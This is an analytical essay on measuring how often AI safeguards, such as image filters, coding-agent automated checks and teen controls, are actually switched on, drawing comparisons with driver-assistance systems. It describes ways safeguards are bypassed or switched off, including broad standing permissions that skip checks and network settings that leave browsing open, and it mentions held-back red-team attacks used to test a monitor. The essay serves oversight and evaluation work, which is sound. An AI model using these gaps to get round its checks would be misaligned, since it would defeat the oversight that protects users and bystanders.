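A few heavy users may account for much of an AI product's activity. Someone can drive only one car at a time, but a developer can run several agents at once or leave them working overnight. Usage can also vary widely among people who use a chatbot in person. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. If 2% did so every day and the average for all teenagers was 15 minutes, they would account for about a quarter of all teenage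 use. An on-rate based on users would count each of them only once.

Use of driver assistance can be uneven too. LeBlanc and colleagues found that 46% of the cars that had engaged Super Cruise used it for no more than a tenth of their motorway distance, and 2% used it for more than three-quarters. But a single car can have only a limited effect on the overall figure, because one person can drive only so far.

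AI products also change much faster than cars. An on-rate from a 2023 car may be useful for years, because the same cars stay on the road and their controls change little. About two months after Anthropic made its automated check the default for many Claude Code users, it said that most Claude apps would follow. In August, Anthropic published a comparison with OpenAI's equivalent the week after OpenAI released a new version. An on-rate for an AI safeguard therefore needs a date and a version number. One advantage of frequent changes is that companies can test a new default on some users before giving it to the rest.

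Administrators often choose settings for other people. Garner Health, a health company, made Anthropic's automated check the default for all 550 of its employees. Administrators can also turn that mode off entirely. If all 550 employees keep the default, a survey of users would count 550 people with the check on because of one decision. Researchers would learn little from that count about what the employees wanted, and it could drop sharply if the administrator changed one setting. Researchers should therefore sample organisations as well as users. The problem is milder with cars, where a previous owner or another member of the household may have chosen the setting.

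The most important difference is that some people switch an AI safeguard off because they want what it prevents. Hardly anyone disables lane-keeping to drive off the road. Speed assistance is a partial exception, because some drivers switch it off intending to speed.

Suppose a million people use an image generator and 95% of them keep its content filter on. Over a year, one in 5,000 of those 950,000 tries to make a seriously harmful image, or 190 attempts. Among the 50,000 who switched the filter off, one in 25 tries, or 2,000 attempts. If the filter blocks 90% of the attempts made while it is on, it stops 171 of the 2,190 total, or about 8%. Multiplying the share of users who keep the filter on (95%) by the share of attempts it blocks when on (90%) would have given 86%.

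The on-rate here is 95%, but *q* in the earlier formula for crashes prevented, which is the share of expected harm that involves people who leave the feature on, would be 9%. The gap between the on-rate and *q* appeared to be much smaller for lane departure warning in the General Motors cars.

Removing the off switch would help, but some people would go elsewhere. If half of the 2,000 attempts moved to a downloaded model with no filter, the filter would examine the other 1,000 plus the original 190. It would stop 1,071 of these, or 49% of the original total. Most of the people it protected would be those the images would have harmed. Many of them may never have used the product, so a count of users does not measure how many people the filter protects.

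### A measurement plan for an AI safeguard

A company should first choose whether to count users, sessions or actions. Suppose 100 people use a coding agent with an automated check for a week. Ninety light users each run five sessions of 20 actions and always leave the check on. Ten heavy users each run 30 sessions of 200 actions and turn the check off for half of them, mostly when they work on live systems. One action in 1,000 could cause serious damage in sessions with the check on, and five in 1,000 in sessions with it off, because those sessions are riskier.

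| Unit | Total | With the check on | On-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (on all week) | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Sessions | 750 | 600 | 80% |
| Actions | 69,000 | 39,000 | 57% |
| Actions that could cause serious damage | 189 | 39 | 21% |

All four rates are correct, but the last is closest to a measure of protection. It is also the hardest to produce, because someone has to judge how much damage each action could do. Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An action that scores 10 may be thousands of times worse than one that scores 5, so averaging the scores would be misleading. Publishing a separate on-rate for actions above each level of severity would be better.

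Evidence from cars shows that people can use a system less in harder conditions. LeBlanc and colleagues found that the odds of a driver engaging Super Cruise on a stretch of motorway were 25% lower in the heaviest rain than in dry weather, and 62% lower when traffic was congested throughout. Super Cruise is a convenience, so drivers may be sensible to use it less in these conditions. But if people used a safeguard in the same way, the share of all use in which it was on would overstate the share of dangerous moments in which it was on.

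#### Recording when the safeguard is off

A log should distinguish lasting from temporary switch-offs. A developer who disables a check for one command is very different from one who never turns it back on, although both have switched it off. IIHS had difficulty making this distinction for Mazdas with a temporary off button. Claude Code users can change modes mid-session with one key combination, so recording the mode only at the start is not enough. The log should show the mode at each action and whether the user, an administrator or the company's default set it.

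When a broad standing permission lets an action past the safeguard, the safeguard should count as off for that action. The share of actions that the safeguard examined is a more reliable measure than a count of these permissions in settings files, because their effect can depend on the mode. Claude Code, for example, ignores the broadest ones only while the automated check is on.

The company also has to define which actions the safeguard should cover. OpenAI says that parents can block code run by ChatGPT Work from connecting to online services, but that this setting does not control search, plugins, apps or the built-in web browser. ChatGPT could therefore still fetch web pages for an account with network access set to "off". If the aim is to keep a teenager's information from leaving the account, the denominator should include every route by which it could leave.

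#### Sampling real use

To estimate how often serious harm occurs, researchers need random samples of all sessions, not just those that an automatic system has flagged. But purely random samples are inefficient when harm is rare. If one session in 10,000 involves serious harm, reviewers who read 10,000 random sessions have a 37% chance of finding none. Car researchers have the same difficulty. In the General Motors study, automatic braking for pedestrians occurred about once every 590,000 miles, or roughly once in 49 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

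Reviewers can solve much of this problem by sampling flagged sessions more heavily than unflagged ones and correcting for the difference. Suppose a company has a million sessions, of which 20,000 are flagged. Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged sessions at random and find serious harm in 40, which implies 400 cases among all flagged sessions. They also read 9,800 of the other 980,000 at random and find two cases, which implies another 200. The estimated total is 600, and looking only at flagged sessions would have missed a third of them. The estimate of 200 is very uncertain because it rests on two cases. The true number among unflagged sessions could be anywhere from about 25 to 700, so the company would need to read more of them to narrow the range.

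#### Planting test cases

Planted cases show how a safeguard performs when the right answer is known. Before the test, researchers should write down which cases the safeguard should catch, how quickly, and what would count as success. Without the number of conversations that should have led to an alert, for example, Tech Times' figure of two alerts in 450 prompts does not give a failure rate. The prompts may have belonged to far fewer conversations, and one alert may be enough for a whole conversation.

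Evaluators should also report results separately for each safeguard. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reports that most of the safeguards failed. That shows how widespread the failures were, but not how often each safeguard failed, and one that fails once in 20 attempts is less urgent to fix than one that never works.

Researchers should keep some cases secret from the company. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check, it kept back a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the improved check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is better evidence of general improvement than a higher score on attacks that Anthropic had already studied. If planted cases involve people, researchers should also obtain general consent in advance, place the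 cases at random points in a session, and plant few enough that users do not start to treat every warning as a test.

#### Letting outsiders check the results

Outside auditors can verify most on-rates without reading anyone's conversations, because they need only settings, times and counts. The General Motors data that researchers analysed on Super Cruise contained no video, audio or driver identities. It did include locations, however, and a car's location every night can reveal where its owner lives. Logs from coding agents can contain file names and passwords. It would be safer for auditors to run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only totals, excluding totals for groups small enough to identify someone.

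Auditors also need to check the log. They could run sessions with known settings and see whether the log records them correctly. Flannagan and colleagues did something similar when they compared the data that cars reported with separate measurements from test drives.

Reviewing harm usually requires reading some content, which makes consent more important. Anthropic examined only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and those users may differ from the rest. Auditors could compare the two groups' settings, block rates and activity. If the differences are large, the results may not apply to everyone.

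### What the rules require and what companies disclose

European law requires some AI companies to monitor their products, but does not explicitly require them to report how many people leave safeguards on. The EU AI Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI in some medical devices. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still meets the act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether people switch a safeguard off or approve everything. But ordinary chatbots and coding agents are not normally classed as high-risk.

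Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring duty as applying from 2 August 2026 to systems in certain regulated products. But under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, the main requirements for those systems do not apply until 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses listed separately in the act, they apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment also replaced a binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. The European Commission could use that guidance to ask for on-rates in several units.

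The largest general-purpose models come under different rules. The AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) calls for developers of models with "systemic risk" to allow a safety margin for mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Developers who sign it must also reassess their safety framework if mitigations have become materially less effective, and a sharp fall in use could be a reason to do so. But the code does not appear to require an on-rate. It lists offering tools to other companies as an example of a mitigation, and that passage does not mention how many of those companies use them.

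The code gives independent evaluators access to models, including the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. They could measure a mitigation's effect by comparing a model with and without it, but they would need data from the developer to learn how often it is on in ordinary use. The code suggests logging that protects privacy as one way to monitor a model, so it allows a developer to collect such data.

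The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could also obtain data under the amended act. If the same company develops both a model and the product built on it, the office can order access to the product, require the company to keep relevant data and appoint outside auditors. It must publish its decisions when it finds a violation or accepts binding commitments, but this does not guarantee that usage figures will become public. The rules for speed assistance in cars explicitly require usage data, but the Commission does not appear to have published any.

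Anthropic has published figures for prompts, sessions and users, but not the share of dangerous actions that its automated check examines. OpenAI's October disclosure of the average time teenagers spend on ChatGPT may help parents judge whether their child's use is unusual, but that average doesn't measure how many teenagers have linked accounts or how reliably parents receive alerts. Meta's figure of 97% for younger American teenagers in its default restrictions does measure how many have the protections on, but it leaves out those who pass as adults.

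### When the on-rate becomes a target

If regulators or customers reward a high on-rate, companies will have an incentive to raise it in the easiest way. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it.

Hiding the off switch is one such means. In 2016, drivers could turn off the lane system with one button press in every model IIHS observed except the Volvo XC90. By 2023, slightly more than half of the observed cars used a settings menu instead. Cox and colleagues consider this a useful design improvement because it seems to have increased use while still letting drivers turn the system off.

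They may be right, but the on-rate can't show whether they are. Suppose a lane system prevents 10% of drift crashes among the 60% of drivers who willingly keep it on. The carmaker then moves the switch into a menu, and the on-rate rises to 75%. If the added drivers benefit as much as the others, and all drivers face the same risk, the reduction among equipped cars rises from 6% to 7.5%. If the added drivers ignore the warnings and resist the steering, the reduction stays at 6%, and if the system distracts them, it could fall below that. A driver who was only briefly irritated would probably benefit, but one who finds the steering frightening might not.

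Raising the on-rate might achieve little. By the earlier estimate, Claude Code's approval prompts would have stopped about 10% of dangerous commands. If Anthropic had removed the option to bypass them, the on-rate would have risen from 75% to 100% of sessions, but the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only to about 14%. Even that assumes these additional users would read prompts as carefully as the testers did. Because they had chosen to bypass the prompts, they might approve them faster, or grant permissions so broad that the prompts seldom appeared.

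Companies could also raise the on-rate by making a feature so insensitive that nobody notices it, or by taking the reading just after an automatic reset. A regulator should therefore look at the on-rate alongside the number of nuisance alerts, the share of planted cases caught and the change in harm among everyone who has the feature. It should also ask whether the controls changed during the period.

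If turning a feature off would do little harm, a company could test how much hiding the switch raises the share of users who leave the feature on. It could give a random 1% of users a visible switch and leave the switch in the menu for everyone else. If 40% of that group turned the feature off, compared with 5% of other users, the feature's high on-rate would mostly reflect how hard the switch is to find. If the two rates were similar, the company would have good evidence that users were content to leave the feature on.

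### What a sound claim must state

A claim about how much protection a safeguard provides should state:

- which harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, and by which routes
- who is in the count and who is missing from it, with the date and version
- the on-rate and its unit, and whether broad permissions and temporary switch-offs count as off
- whether users, administrators or defaults chose the settings
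- how often the safeguard works in cases known to be dangerous, including whether people heed it
- the size of the effect and its margin of error, and whether it applies to everyone who has the safeguard or only to those who keep it on
- who checked the data.

For the invented coding agent, a company could say: "In November, a million accounts had version 3 of our automated check. It examined 57% of all actions and 21% of those that could cause serious damage. It blocked 90% of planted dangerous actions. In a randomised trial, accounts given the check had 18% fewer serious incidents, counting those whose users turned it off. Outside auditors checked the logs and the trial."

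Readers could test whether these figures are consistent. If the check examines 21% of dangerous actions and blocks 90% of those, it should prevent about 19% of serious incidents, close to the 18% in the trial. A trial result of 60% would suggest that the company had misjudged which actions were dangerous, that the check had changed how people used the agent, or that something had gone wrong with the trial.
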